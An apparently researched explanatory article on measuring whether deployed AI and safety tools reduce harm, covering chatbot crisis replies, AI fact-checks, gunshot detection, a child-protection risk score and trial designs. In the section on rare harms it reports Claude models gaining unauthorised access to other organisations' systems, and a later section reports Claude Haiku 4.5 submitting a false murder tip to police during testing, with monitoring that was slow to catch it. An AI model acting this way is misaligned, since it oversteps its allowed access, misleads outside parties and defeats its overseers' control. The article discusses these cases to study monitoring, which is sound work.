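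Users did not always overrate the assistant's help, though. In the biology laboratory, people with models became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Novices working at a computer were overconfident with or without models. Those without models were right only about 35% of the time when they felt completely sure. Models made people more confident and brought their confidence somewhat closer to their accuracy.

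What people can observe may explain much of this. A novice whose experiment fails finds out within days and can see that the advice wasn't enough. The health workers referred their patients to a physician and, as far as the study's design shows, got no feedback on their plans. The developers knew when they had finished each task, but they did each one only once, with or without AI, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way.

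## Do safety tools that detect harm reduce it?

Some safety tools probably reduce harm, but developers rarely publish evidence that they do. A safety tool is a system meant to detect or prevent harm, such as a filter for dangerous requests, a chatbot feature that recognises users in crisis, or a monitor for AI agents. In a field experiment in Colorado, giving social workers a risk score seems to have reduced children's injuries. For most other tools, the published figures show how much harm the tool finds or what happens next, but not whether anyone is safer.

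### Four claims about a safety tool

Someone who says that a safety tool works may mean any of four things:

1. Detection: the tool flags most of the dangerous cases without too many false alarms.
2. Response: a person or another system acts on the flag, soon enough to matter.
3. Effect: the people concerned come to less harm because of the response.
4. Total harm: fewer people come to harm overall, including people the tool never flagged.

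The first three claims follow the same chain as a fall-risk score, from flag to changed care to outcome. The claim about total harm is separate because a response that works in one place can lead to harm in another. Police officers sent to one address are not available for the next call, and someone refused by one chatbot may get the answer from another. People who mean harm also adapt to fixed filters, so an early benefit may not last.

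Developers mostly report figures on detection and response. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes to how the chatbot handles users in distress. SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology* advertises ShotSpotter, a network of acoustic sensors that alerts police to gunfire. Another ShotSpotter page cites research on gun violence.

| Published figure | Source | What it measures |
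|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | How common the problem is |
| Over 95% "reliability" in long test conversations about self-harm | OpenAI | Response |
| 35% more precise gunshot locations | SoundThinking | Detection |
| 30% faster emergency medical response | SoundThinking | Response |
| 78% more shell casings recovered | SoundThinking | Response |
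| Serious gun violence about 46% lower in a Cincinnati study | ShotSpotter | Total harm |

Only the last figure is about harm. Finding more shell casings suggests that officers reached the right place and searched it, which may help an investigation but doesn't by itself protect anyone.

### When the harm is rare

Even very accurate detection can be hard to act on when the harm is rare. If a company screened ten million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, with a tool that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the tool would flag about 99 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones.

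| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The tool misses just one dangerous conversation, but only about 1% of its flags are correct. It is still a very effective filter, because reviewers looking for the dangerous conversations search about 10,000 conversations instead of ten million.

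Reading every flagged conversation at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, or a day's work for 105 people. If the ten million conversations are one day's traffic, the company needs that many reviewers every day. If it has 20, they will read about a fifth of the flagged conversations and see about 19 of the 99 dangerous ones, assuming the tool doesn't tell them which to read first. Although the tool's sensitivity is 99%, reviewers would then see only about 19% of all dangerous conversations.

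Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose all 105 are available, and they recognise 90% of the dangerous conversations but wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones. They would pass on 89 real cases and 200 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the cases they pass on would still be false.

Raising the tool's sensitivity to 100% would help reviewers find one more dangerous conversation. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If a stricter setting cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% but also cut sensitivity to 80%, the tool would flag about 1,080 conversations. Twenty reviewers could easily read those in a day and find up to 80 dangerous conversations instead of 19. A company that compared the two settings by sensitivity alone would choose the one that protects fewer people.

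The company could also choose a response mild enough to use for everyone the tool flags. Showing 10,099 people a helpline number does little harm if most of them don't need it, but sending the police to 10,099 homes would be indefensible. OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off in a footnote that compares detecting unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real case with even rarer events. The company knew of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it searched about 481 million of its models' transcripts for more. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is one incident for every 2.3 million flags.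 At five minutes per transcript, human reviewers would have needed nearly 400 working years to check the flagged transcripts.

An AI reviewer solves the staffing problem, but it is hard to measure how many incidents it misses. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a reviewer that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 40% of the time.

### Chatbot replies to users in crisis

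Signs of suicidal thinking are much more common than the dangers in the invented example. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that they appeared in 0.05% of messages. At that rate, about one in three alarms would be correct for a tool with 99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false alarm rate. But many people who write such messages are not in immediate danger, so if the tool looked only for emergencies, a smaller share of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI warns that small changes in its methods can change its estimates a lot.

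The response usually comes from the chatbot itself, so nobody has to wait for a reviewer. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. ChatGPT also moves some sensitive conversations to safer models and suggests breaks during long sessions. The company assessed the new replies in three ways:

| Topic | Replies that comply with OpenAI's guidelines in an automated test (previous GPT-5 → new) | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Estimated drop in non-compliant replies in real use |
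|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | 42% | About 80% |

These are large improvements in the replies. The automated tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so 91% doesn't mean 9% of ordinary replies about suicide are bad. However, OpenAI used the same guidelines to teach the model and to score it, and a model can learn to satisfy a guideline without becoming more helpful. The clinicians' ratings are therefore a better check. They show smaller gains than the automated test on psychosis and emotional reliance, although the comparison is with a different older model. Even the clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies, so there is no single standard for a good reply.

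None of these figures measures what happened to the users. OpenAI did not report how many rang a helpline, talked to a friend or harmed themselves after the conversation. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between users who received the new replies and similar users who received the old ones. In a later post, OpenAI describes "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context from earlier conversations. These are also meant to improve detection, in this case of risks that build up over time.

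The new replies may well help. At a rate of 0.15%, 150,000 of every 100 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so replies that helped one in a hundred of them would help 1,500 people a week. But users who get a helpline number each time they mention despair might also stop mentioning it, or move to a less careful chatbot. Ratings of the replies can't show which of these effects occur.

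### AI fact checks

Misinformation is easier to study because researchers can measure directly whether people believe a false headline. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 real political headlines to 2,159 people in the United States. Half of the headlines were true. ChatGPT 3.5 had checked each one beforehand:

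| | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no fact checks, ChatGPT's checks, a button that revealed ChatGPT's checks, or checks written by people. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes (or would share) minus the share of false ones.

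| Compared with people who saw no fact checks | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's checks always shown | −4.5 points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9) | −0.4 (−3.9 to 3.1) |
| ChatGPT's checks behind a button | −0.3 (−5.5 to 5.0) | −0.7 (−4.2 to 2.9) |
| Checks written by people | +18.1 (12.0 to 24.0) | +9.0 (4.9 to 13.3) |

ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Belief in the four true headlines it mislabeled as false fell by about 13 percentage points, and belief in the two false headlines it labeled as uncertain rose by about 9.

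ChatGPT was accurate only about the false headlines, so this is not quite a case of an accurate tool that failed to help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, puts its overall accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as a wrong answer. Checks written by people improved discernment almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines, by about 16 points, and hardly changed belief in false ones. The participants mostly needed reassurance about true news, but ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, a failure that a detection rate for false headlines does not measure.

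The comparison between human and AI checks also isn't fair. Participants who saw ChatGPT's checks knew their source, but those who saw the human checks did not, so distrust of AI may account for part of the gap.

Better systems may help people more. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports an experiment in which a live chatbot did help people judge headlines. It suggests three reasons why DeVerna and colleagues found a different result. They used ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web and had not been set up for fact-checking, some of their headlines were older, and their participants saw screenshots instead of being able to ask questions. Because the studies differed in all three ways, any of these could be the explanation. Wrong verdicts still swayed people in the newer study, so a more convincing chatbot could also do more damage when it is wrong.

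### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter's sensors can alert police to gunfire that nobody reports, and more than 170 American cities and towns have adopted the system, according to the National Institute of Justice. But when a shooting injures someone, police often hear about it without the sensors.

The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) covers a one-year pilot in three square miles of Durham, North Carolina. The gunshot detection system sent alerts for 26 of 52 serious incidents, while residents called 911 about 50 of them, so police could have learned of at most two through ShotSpotter alone. The system also more than doubled the number of gunshot notifications. Nearly all the additional ones must have concerned gunfire without a serious incident, or noises that were not gunfire. The median police response was 1.2 minutes faster,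 but the researchers could not tell whether the pilot had affected gun violence.

A much larger study, Piza's *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, used over 15 years of data from Chicago and Kansas City. Piza reports that officers stopped closer to the reported gunfire when they responded to an alert than when they responded to a 911 call, and that police recovered more guns in the areas with sensors. But the system had no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or other violent gun crimes, and police did not solve a larger share of cases.

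The response therefore improved without a measurable reduction in harm. A sensor can detect a shot only after someone has fired it, but the system could still save a victim by bringing help sooner, or prevent later shootings by leading to arrests or deterring people from shooting. Piza's results on fatal shootings and solved cases give little evidence that it saves victims or leads to arrests, and the lack of any drop in shootings is evidence against deterrence.

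Topper and Ferrazares (2023), in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, found that ShotSpotter alerts also delayed Chicago officers' response to 911 emergencies, because the alerts were sending them to about 70 possible shootings a day. A city's police can respond faster to gunfire and more slowly to everything else, so a figure for one kind of call can't show that total harm fell.

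The Cincinnati study that the company cites found a reduction of about 46%, compared with both the earlier period and areas without sensors. This is evidence about the right outcome, but the company describes ShotSpotter as part of a broader strategy against gun crime, and other parts of such a strategy could also reduce shootings. An effect close to that size should also have been visible in Chicago and Kansas City. Sensors alone probably do not reduce shootings much, although they might help a police force that has enough officers and detectives to follow up the alerts. The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (2025) similarly recommends hiring enough staff to answer calls and support investigations before considering whether the extra information is worth its price.

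### A risk score that seems to have protected children

In a randomised trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022, social workers in a large Colorado county had better results with a tool that was far from perfectly accurate (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*).

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of reports. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the child would enter foster care within two years. That likelihood was less than 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The AUC was 0.76. Most of the score's predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection services. The score did not use the new allegation, which the team had heard before it saw the score.

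The trial covered 4,681 children. The researchers randomised them by household, so siblings were in the same group and stayed there if someone reported the family again. Teams could see the score for only one group, and they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of those cases.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from the whole state. Their main measure was an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect. Entry into foster care would have been a poor measure of harm because it partly depends on what social workers decide.

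| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of possible harm | – | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 1,000 children | 166 | 34 fewer (21%) | 0.068 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol per 1,000 children | 79 | 34 fewer (44%) | 0.063 |
| Urgent admissions per 1,000 children | 543 | 69 fewer (13%) | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index, per 1,000 | 15 | 9 fewer (60%) | 0.004 |

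The evidence is good but not conclusive. The p-value for the index is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. The 95% confidence interval for injuries runs from about 71 fewer admissions per 1,000 children to 3 more. The result for the worst 1% is the clearest, but it wasn't part of the original plan.

Several checks suggest that the effect is real. All six kinds of visit became less common, and other ways of combining them gave similar results. Technical problems hid the score for 11% of the children whose teams should have seen it, and their outcomes were about the same as the control group's. Total hospital visits did not fall significantly, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals.

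The score seems to have helped teams choose better among families with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score prompted them to discuss family structure and recent changes, and the gains were greatest in complicated cases. Many high-scoring children already had open cases, and in the previous year child protection workers had investigated 30% of those with the top score, so another visit might have added little. As with the reminders to students in New York, the people at highest risk were not necessarily those with the most to gain.

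In Utrecht, anaesthetists who saw a probability without a recommendation changed their prescribing, but patients didn't clearly benefit. The Colorado teams also saw a number without a recommendation, but they had just heard important information that the score didn't include, and they had to discuss the case and agree on a decision. The score may also have saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history. The trial can't show which of these differences mattered, because every team worked in much the same way.

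Grimon and Mills also checked whether the scores harmed other children. If scores had drawn attention away from the control group, those children should have done worse on days when teams saw scores for many other families. They found no sign of this, but their estimates were imprecise. False alarms also matter, because an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic. Teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. This gap largely disappeared when teams had the score, but some groups had as few as 23 children, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

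### A false tip to the police

Oversight of AI agents can detect a harmful action too late to do anything about it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

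The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates of what followed:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 8 October | The company and the police meet | 82 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detection, but after Anthropic discovered the incident, it took another nine days to tell them. Anthropic had kept records of what its model did, and its review found the false tip, so the review succeeded if judged only by whether it found the incident. But Anthropic shut down the testing process only after the discovery, so for ten weeks nothing in its oversight would have stopped the process from sending more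 false tips.

The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached the police centre that vets such information. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of the outcome, but Anthropic's monitoring did nothing to limit the damage. If the tip had looked more credible, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone at the company noticed.

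Anthropic has since added a validation step to the tests. It has also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Turning off access prevents false tips from these tests even without monitoring, but makes the tests less realistic. Once access is restored, the monitoring's speed will matter as much as its reliability, because a form takes seconds to submit.

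## How can the effect of a system already in use be measured?

Researchers measure the effect of a system already in use by comparing outcomes for everyone offered it, including those who don't use it, with outcomes for similar people who weren't offered it. Finding those similar people is the hard part, because nearly everyone may have access once a hospital or company has installed a system. Researchers therefore look for people who get it later, give it up for a while or narrowly miss qualifying for it. The comparison is most reliable when chance determines who doesn't have access.

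### Why not compare users with non-users?

Suppose the hypothetical hospital lets nurses decide when to open its fall-risk score. They open it for 300 patients who look unsteady but not for the other 700. Suppose also that using the score prevents a third of the falls among those 300.

| | Patients | Falls if the hospital had no score | Falls with the score available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse opens the score | 300 | 18 (6.0%) | 12 (4.0%) |
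| Nurse ignores it | 700 | 12 (1.7%) | 12 (1.7%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 24 (2.4%) |

Comparing all 1,000 patients with 1,000 similar patients in a hospital without the score correctly shows that the score prevents six falls. Researchers call this an intention-to-treat comparison. It includes the patients whose nurses ignored the score, because some staff won't use a tool even after their hospital buys it. Comparing only the first 1,000 patients with each other makes the score look harmful, because those whose nurses use it fall more than twice as often as the others.

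The effect on the patients whose nurses did use it follows by division:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ difference in the share who use it

Here, dividing 0.6 percentage points by 30% gives 2 percentage points, which matches the drop from 6% to 4%. The division is valid only if the offer doesn't affect people who don't take it up.

With AI assistants, the bias may well be in the opposite direction, because keen and productive people often adopt new tools first. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of coding agents, tries to correct for this by matching software projects that adopted an agent with projects that had been similarly active, and by using late adopters as a comparison for early ones. The models that predicted adoption had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, which means that adopters were easy to tell apart from most other projects, so close matches may have been scarce. The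 study also could not measure how heavily developers used the agents.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) follows developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As a check, the researchers pretended that everyone had adopted it a year earlier and, as expected, found no effect at the false date. But a developer might adopt the agent because they are about to start an ambitious project, and checking dates can't rule that out. Firmer evidence would require adoption to depend on something developers don't control, such as a regional roll-out or an eligibility cut-off.

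### Ways to form a comparison group

| Design | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation | A switch for each person | People in the two groups share advice or access |
| Cluster randomisation | Many separate wards, homes or teams | There are few clusters, and they differ by chance |
| Staggered roll-out | Control over the order and the dates | The roll-out speeds up, or the effect is slow to appear |
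| Held-back group | Permission to make a random few wait | The group is too small, or its members find another way in |
| Random encouragement | A prompt that changes use and nothing else | The prompt hardly changes use |
| Alert threshold | A fixed cut-off with many people near it | Staff adjust scores, or other care changes at the same cut-off |
| Interrupted time series | Regular measurements from long before and after | Something else changes at about the same time |

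Randomising individuals suits short tasks that people do alone. For *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Google tested AI coding features that were already available across the company. It recruited its own engineers, trained them all to use the features, gave them the same task, and randomly assigned each to work with the features on or off.

When staff could carry over what they learn from one patient to the next, as in the Utrecht trial, researchers randomise clinicians or whole wards instead of patients. Wallace, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)*, recommend this design and suggest adding groups that get different amounts of support. In one such trial, hospitals put low, moderate or high effort into introducing a pneumonia guideline. If a tool works only with a lot of support, a trial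 that tests only one level of support could miss that.

In a staggered roll-out, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every ward eventually gets the system, in random order. At any point during the roll-out, researchers can compare the wards that have the system with those still waiting. More wards have it later in the trial, so the analysis must separate the system's effect from winter infections and other changes over the same months.

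A company can instead release a system to nearly everyone and withhold it from a small random group. This allows a long follow-up, but the group's size limits the precision. If 5,000 of 100,000 users have to wait for the system, comparing them with the other 95,000 is about as precise as comparing two groups of 9,500.

Randomly encouraging some staff to use a system can measure its effect even if everyone keeps access. Suppose a training session raises use of the fall-risk score from 30% of patients to 50%, and using the score lowers the risk of a fall by 2 percentage points for each additional patient. The overall fall rate would drop by only 0.4 points. Detecting an effect a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people. The session must also affect falls only through use of the score. If it also reminds nurses to move walking aids closer to the bed, the estimated effect of the score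 will include the benefit of the reminder.

### A roll-out that outran its trial

In 2017, University Hospital Coventry trained staff on all 36 wards to follow national guidelines on preventing falls. The chief nurse asked outside researchers to evaluate the project, and the hospital agreed to randomise the order of training for 19 of the wards. *An opportunistic evaluation of a routine service improvement project to reduce falls* (Sheppard, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) reports that a senior manager thought it would be wrong to delay a service she expected to help patients. All 19 wards were therefore trained within two months, which left almost no time to compare trained wards with untrained ones.

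The researchers switched to an interrupted time series, which compares the trend after a change with the trend before it. They had monthly data from June 2015 to April 2018. Falls averaged 6.62 per 1,000 bed days before the training and 5.89 afterwards, a drop of 11%.

That drop is weak evidence by itself, because falls may already have been declining by about 1% a month, though that estimate is uncertain and there may have been no decline. Roughly 18 months separate the midpoints of the two periods, so a 1% monthly decline alone could have lowered the rate by about 16%. The time series analysis therefore tests for a change in the trend. The rate of falls did not change suddenly when the training began (rate ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14), but afterwards it declined by about 3% a month (1% to 5%).

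This may be because staff slowly put the training into practice. It could also be due to anything else that changed at the hospital in mid-2017, since every ward received the training and none was left for comparison. In the first month, falls dropped by 63% on a urology ward and more than tripled on a stroke ward. With so many wards, some of this difference is probably chance. Sheppard and colleagues could not explain why the wards differed so much, because nobody measured how well staff followed the guidelines.

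Keeping to the randomised order would not have been enough to fix the trial. Any benefit built up over many months, so the last wards would have needed to wait much longer than two months. Sheppard and colleagues argue that the time series was still better than no evaluation, which seems right.

Repeating the change in several places, especially on different dates, makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the result. *Evaluation of a Patient-Centered Fall-Prevention Tool Kit to Reduce Falls and Injuries* (Dykes, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used a time series for 37,231 patients on 14 units in three American medical centres. After the units introduced the tool kit, falls were 15% less frequent and falls with injuries were 34% less frequent.

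A software system can also be switched on and off repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues mention a study in which heart tracings were printed with a probability of a blocked blood supply during some periods and with only the usual header during others. If outcomes change at every switch, a single outside event can't be the cause. But doctors may remember in the off periods what they learned in the on periods, which would hide some of the effect.

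### On either side of an alert threshold

Many alerts go off at a fixed score. If the cut-off is 65, patients who score 64 are much like patients who score 65, but only those who score 65 trigger the alert. A jump in outcomes at the cut-off therefore estimates the effect of the alert on patients with scores near 65. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026) explain the method in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, using a study of whether the dye used in certain lung scans damages the kidneys. Doctors usually ordered the scan if a blood test for clots was above a cut-off. Among all 156,028 patients, those above the cut-off were about ten years older than those below it, which would bias a simple comparison. Close to the cut-off, the age difference was much smaller.

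Crossing the cut-off changed a standard measure of kidney function by −0.1 units (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1). Doctors didn't always follow the rule, so the researchers divided this effect by the change in the share of patients scanned. The result was −0.4 units (−4.9 to 4.0) for patients scanned because of the cut-off. The fall-risk score example used the same division, which widens the interval when a cut-off changes care for only some patients.

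The design can't show what would happen to patients far from the cut-off. It also fails if staff raise scores above the cut-off to get patients more attention. Researchers can check for this by looking for an unusual number of patients just above the cut-off, and for unexpected jumps in age or previous illness there.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to an alert at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, a model from Epic gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of getting worse. When the score reached 65, the system alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist. Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the cut-off.

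| At the cut-off | Change with the alert (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency team call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| The first outcome, among patients whose scores nobody saw | +2.7 | −3.7 to 9.1 |

As a check, the last row covers patients from before the launch or on other wards. It shows no clear jump, which suggests that a score of 65 isn't special by itself. The main result is less secure, because its interval included zero when the researchers used patients more than nine points from the cut-off. The outcome also depends partly on staff decisions, since a doctor already at the bedside may not need to call the emergency team, even if the patient is just as ill.

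Gallo and colleagues recognised another problem with using each patient's highest score. An early alert changes the patient's care, which can change later scores. Hait's *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. In one hypothetical case, alerts lower some patients' later scores and raise others', so the group just above the cut-off gains patients who would otherwise have scored much higher. Without treatment, 40% of this group would have a bad outcome, compared with 35% of the group just below. The alert cuts the 40% to 36%, a benefit of four percentage points, but it looks harmful when the 36% is compared with the 35%.

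The usual check would miss this error, because as many patients leave the group just above the cut-off as join it. Looking only at patients closer to the cut-off doesn't help, but using each patient's first score would, provided that early and late alerts are equally effective. Hait does not claim that the Stanford result is wrong, and Gallo and colleagues found little delay between patients' first score above 65 and their highest one. They expected any such error to hide a benefit, but in Hait's model it can make the benefit look either smaller or larger than it is.

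### Taking a system away

A hospital can also test a system by removing it from some wards, as in the trials that dropped fall-risk scores. Managers deciding whether to keep a costly tool need to know only that patients don't do much worse without it. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance the largest increase in harm they would accept in return for the savings, called the margin. Removal counts as non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for the increase in harm lies below the margin.

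In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested alarms that go off when a patient gets up. The trial covered 18 wards in Melbourne over ten months. Pairs of wards switched in random order from their current use of alarms to either reduced use or none. A committee of managers and clinicians from the hospitals voted that the alarms would have to prevent two falls per 1,000 bed days to justify their cost and the disturbed sleep. On a full 30-bed ward, that is about two falls a month.

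| Compared with current use | Extra falls per 1,000 bed days | Upper limit for the non-inferiority test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced use | 0.22 | 2.00 | Just within the margin |
| No alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 | Uncertain |

Neither change made a statistically significant difference to falls, but only reduced use passed the test against the margin. A trial can fail to find harm because it is small, and the margin is there to prevent such a result from being treated as proof of safety. Reduced use would also have failed if the committee had voted for a margin of one fall instead of two.

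Poor adherence is a more serious problem in this kind of trial than in an ordinary one, because if wards assigned to give up alarms keep using them, the groups become more alike and removal looks safer than it is. In Melbourne, wards assigned to use no alarms complied in only 29 of 45 monthly records, and those assigned to reduced use were in the intended range in 22 of 45. Alarm use still fell substantially overall, so the trial was informative, but a result right at the edge of the margin deserves some doubt.

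Removing a system doesn't always undo the effects of introducing it. Nurses may keep good habits they learned from a checklist, so removing it would show no loss even though it had helped. The opposite may be more common with AI assistants. Programmers who have relied on one for two years may be slower without it than they were before they had it. A trial that took the assistant away would correctly estimate what they would lose now, but overstate what they had gained from it.

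### What silent running can test

Before a system goes live, a hospital can run it silently, recording its outputs without showing them to anyone. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how one NHS service did this with software that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays. Because radiologists could not see the outputs, the software's errors could not affect patients.

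Silent running is a good test of accuracy on a hospital's own patients, partly because nobody acts on the outputs, which could distort the results. It also shows how many alerts staff would get. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020), for example, researchers counted the alerts that past patients would have triggered in a model that calculated hospital patients' risk of deterioration every hour.

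| Risk that triggers an alert | What counts as an alert | Alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Every hour above the cut-off | 3,637,960 | 87,320 (2.4%) |
| 1% | First alert only | 248,356 | 14,626 (5.9%) |
| 4% | First alert only | 61,753 | 8,351 (13.5%) |

The first two rows describe the same model and patients, so a hospital has to decide what a nurse would receive before it judges the false alarms.

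None of these figures can show a benefit, because care stays the same whatever the model predicts. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. A hospital can use silent running to decide whether to recalibrate a model or postpone its launch, but once the model's outputs affect care, judging their effect requires a comparison designed to identify causes, ideally a randomised one.

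### How many people a trial needs

The hypothetical fall-risk score prevented 1.9 falls per 1,000 patients, lowering the risk from 3.0% to about 2.8%. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups. The calculation gives about 120,000 patients per group, or 240,000 in total, which is a year's patients from 240 wards that each admit 1,000 a year.

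Randomising whole wards or homes raises the number further, because people in the same place share staff, routines and surroundings. The intra-cluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With m people in each cluster, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Meyer and colleagues planned the Hamburg nursing-home trial assuming 20 residents per home and an ICC of 0.075, which gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.075 ≈ 2.4. They needed 1,080 residents to detect a drop from 45% to 30% in the share who fell. Without clustering, they would have needed about 445.

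| Falls prevented per 1,000 patients | Patients per group, randomised individually | In clusters of 20, with an ICC of 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| 3.8 | 29,000 | 70,000 |

Adding people to existing clusters soon adds little information. At this ICC, 20 residents from one home provide about as much information as eight unrelated people, and 100 residents about as much as 12. Recruiting more homes is better. The ICC tends to be much smaller for rare outcomes, but hospital wards are large. With 1,000 patients per ward, even an ICC of 0.001 doubles the sample size needed.

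Doubling the effect cuts the required sample to about a quarter, so a hospital that can get staff to act on twice as many correct flags should do so before the trial. It can also calculate the score in the comparison group without showing it to staff, then compare only flagged patients. In this example, that would reduce admissions per group from 120,000 to about 91,000, and the researchers would need to follow up only the flagged third. But they would miss any harm to unflagged patients whose nurses watched them less closely.

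### Trials of people using language models

Trials of AI assistants have their own problems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of human uplift, mostly randomised controlled trials (RCTs). The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

A common problem is contamination, where people in the comparison group use AI even though they are supposed to work without it. Patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug on their own, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If 90% of the group assigned to use a model and 30% of the comparison group use one, the measured effect is only about 60% of the effect of use, and the trial needs nearly three times as many people as it would if everyone followed their assignment. Paying participants for good results makes the task more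 realistic but also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat by using AI.

The experts suggested blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops and offering an amnesty at the end, so that people could admit to breaking the rules without losing their payment. An amnesty helps estimate how much contamination there was. Removing the people who confess is riskier, because they may have been the ones who were struggling, and without them the groups would no longer be alike.

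The model can also change during a trial. One expert noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a change affects all users at once, the comparison remains fair, but it measures a changing product. If some people finish before the change and others after it, their results are no longer comparable. Paskov and colleagues report that experts want developers to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

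Users also differ in how well they can use a model. A beginner may get little from it at first and much more after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill at the start and balance it between the groups, or they can train everyone. Training makes the groups more alike, but the result then applies to trained users.

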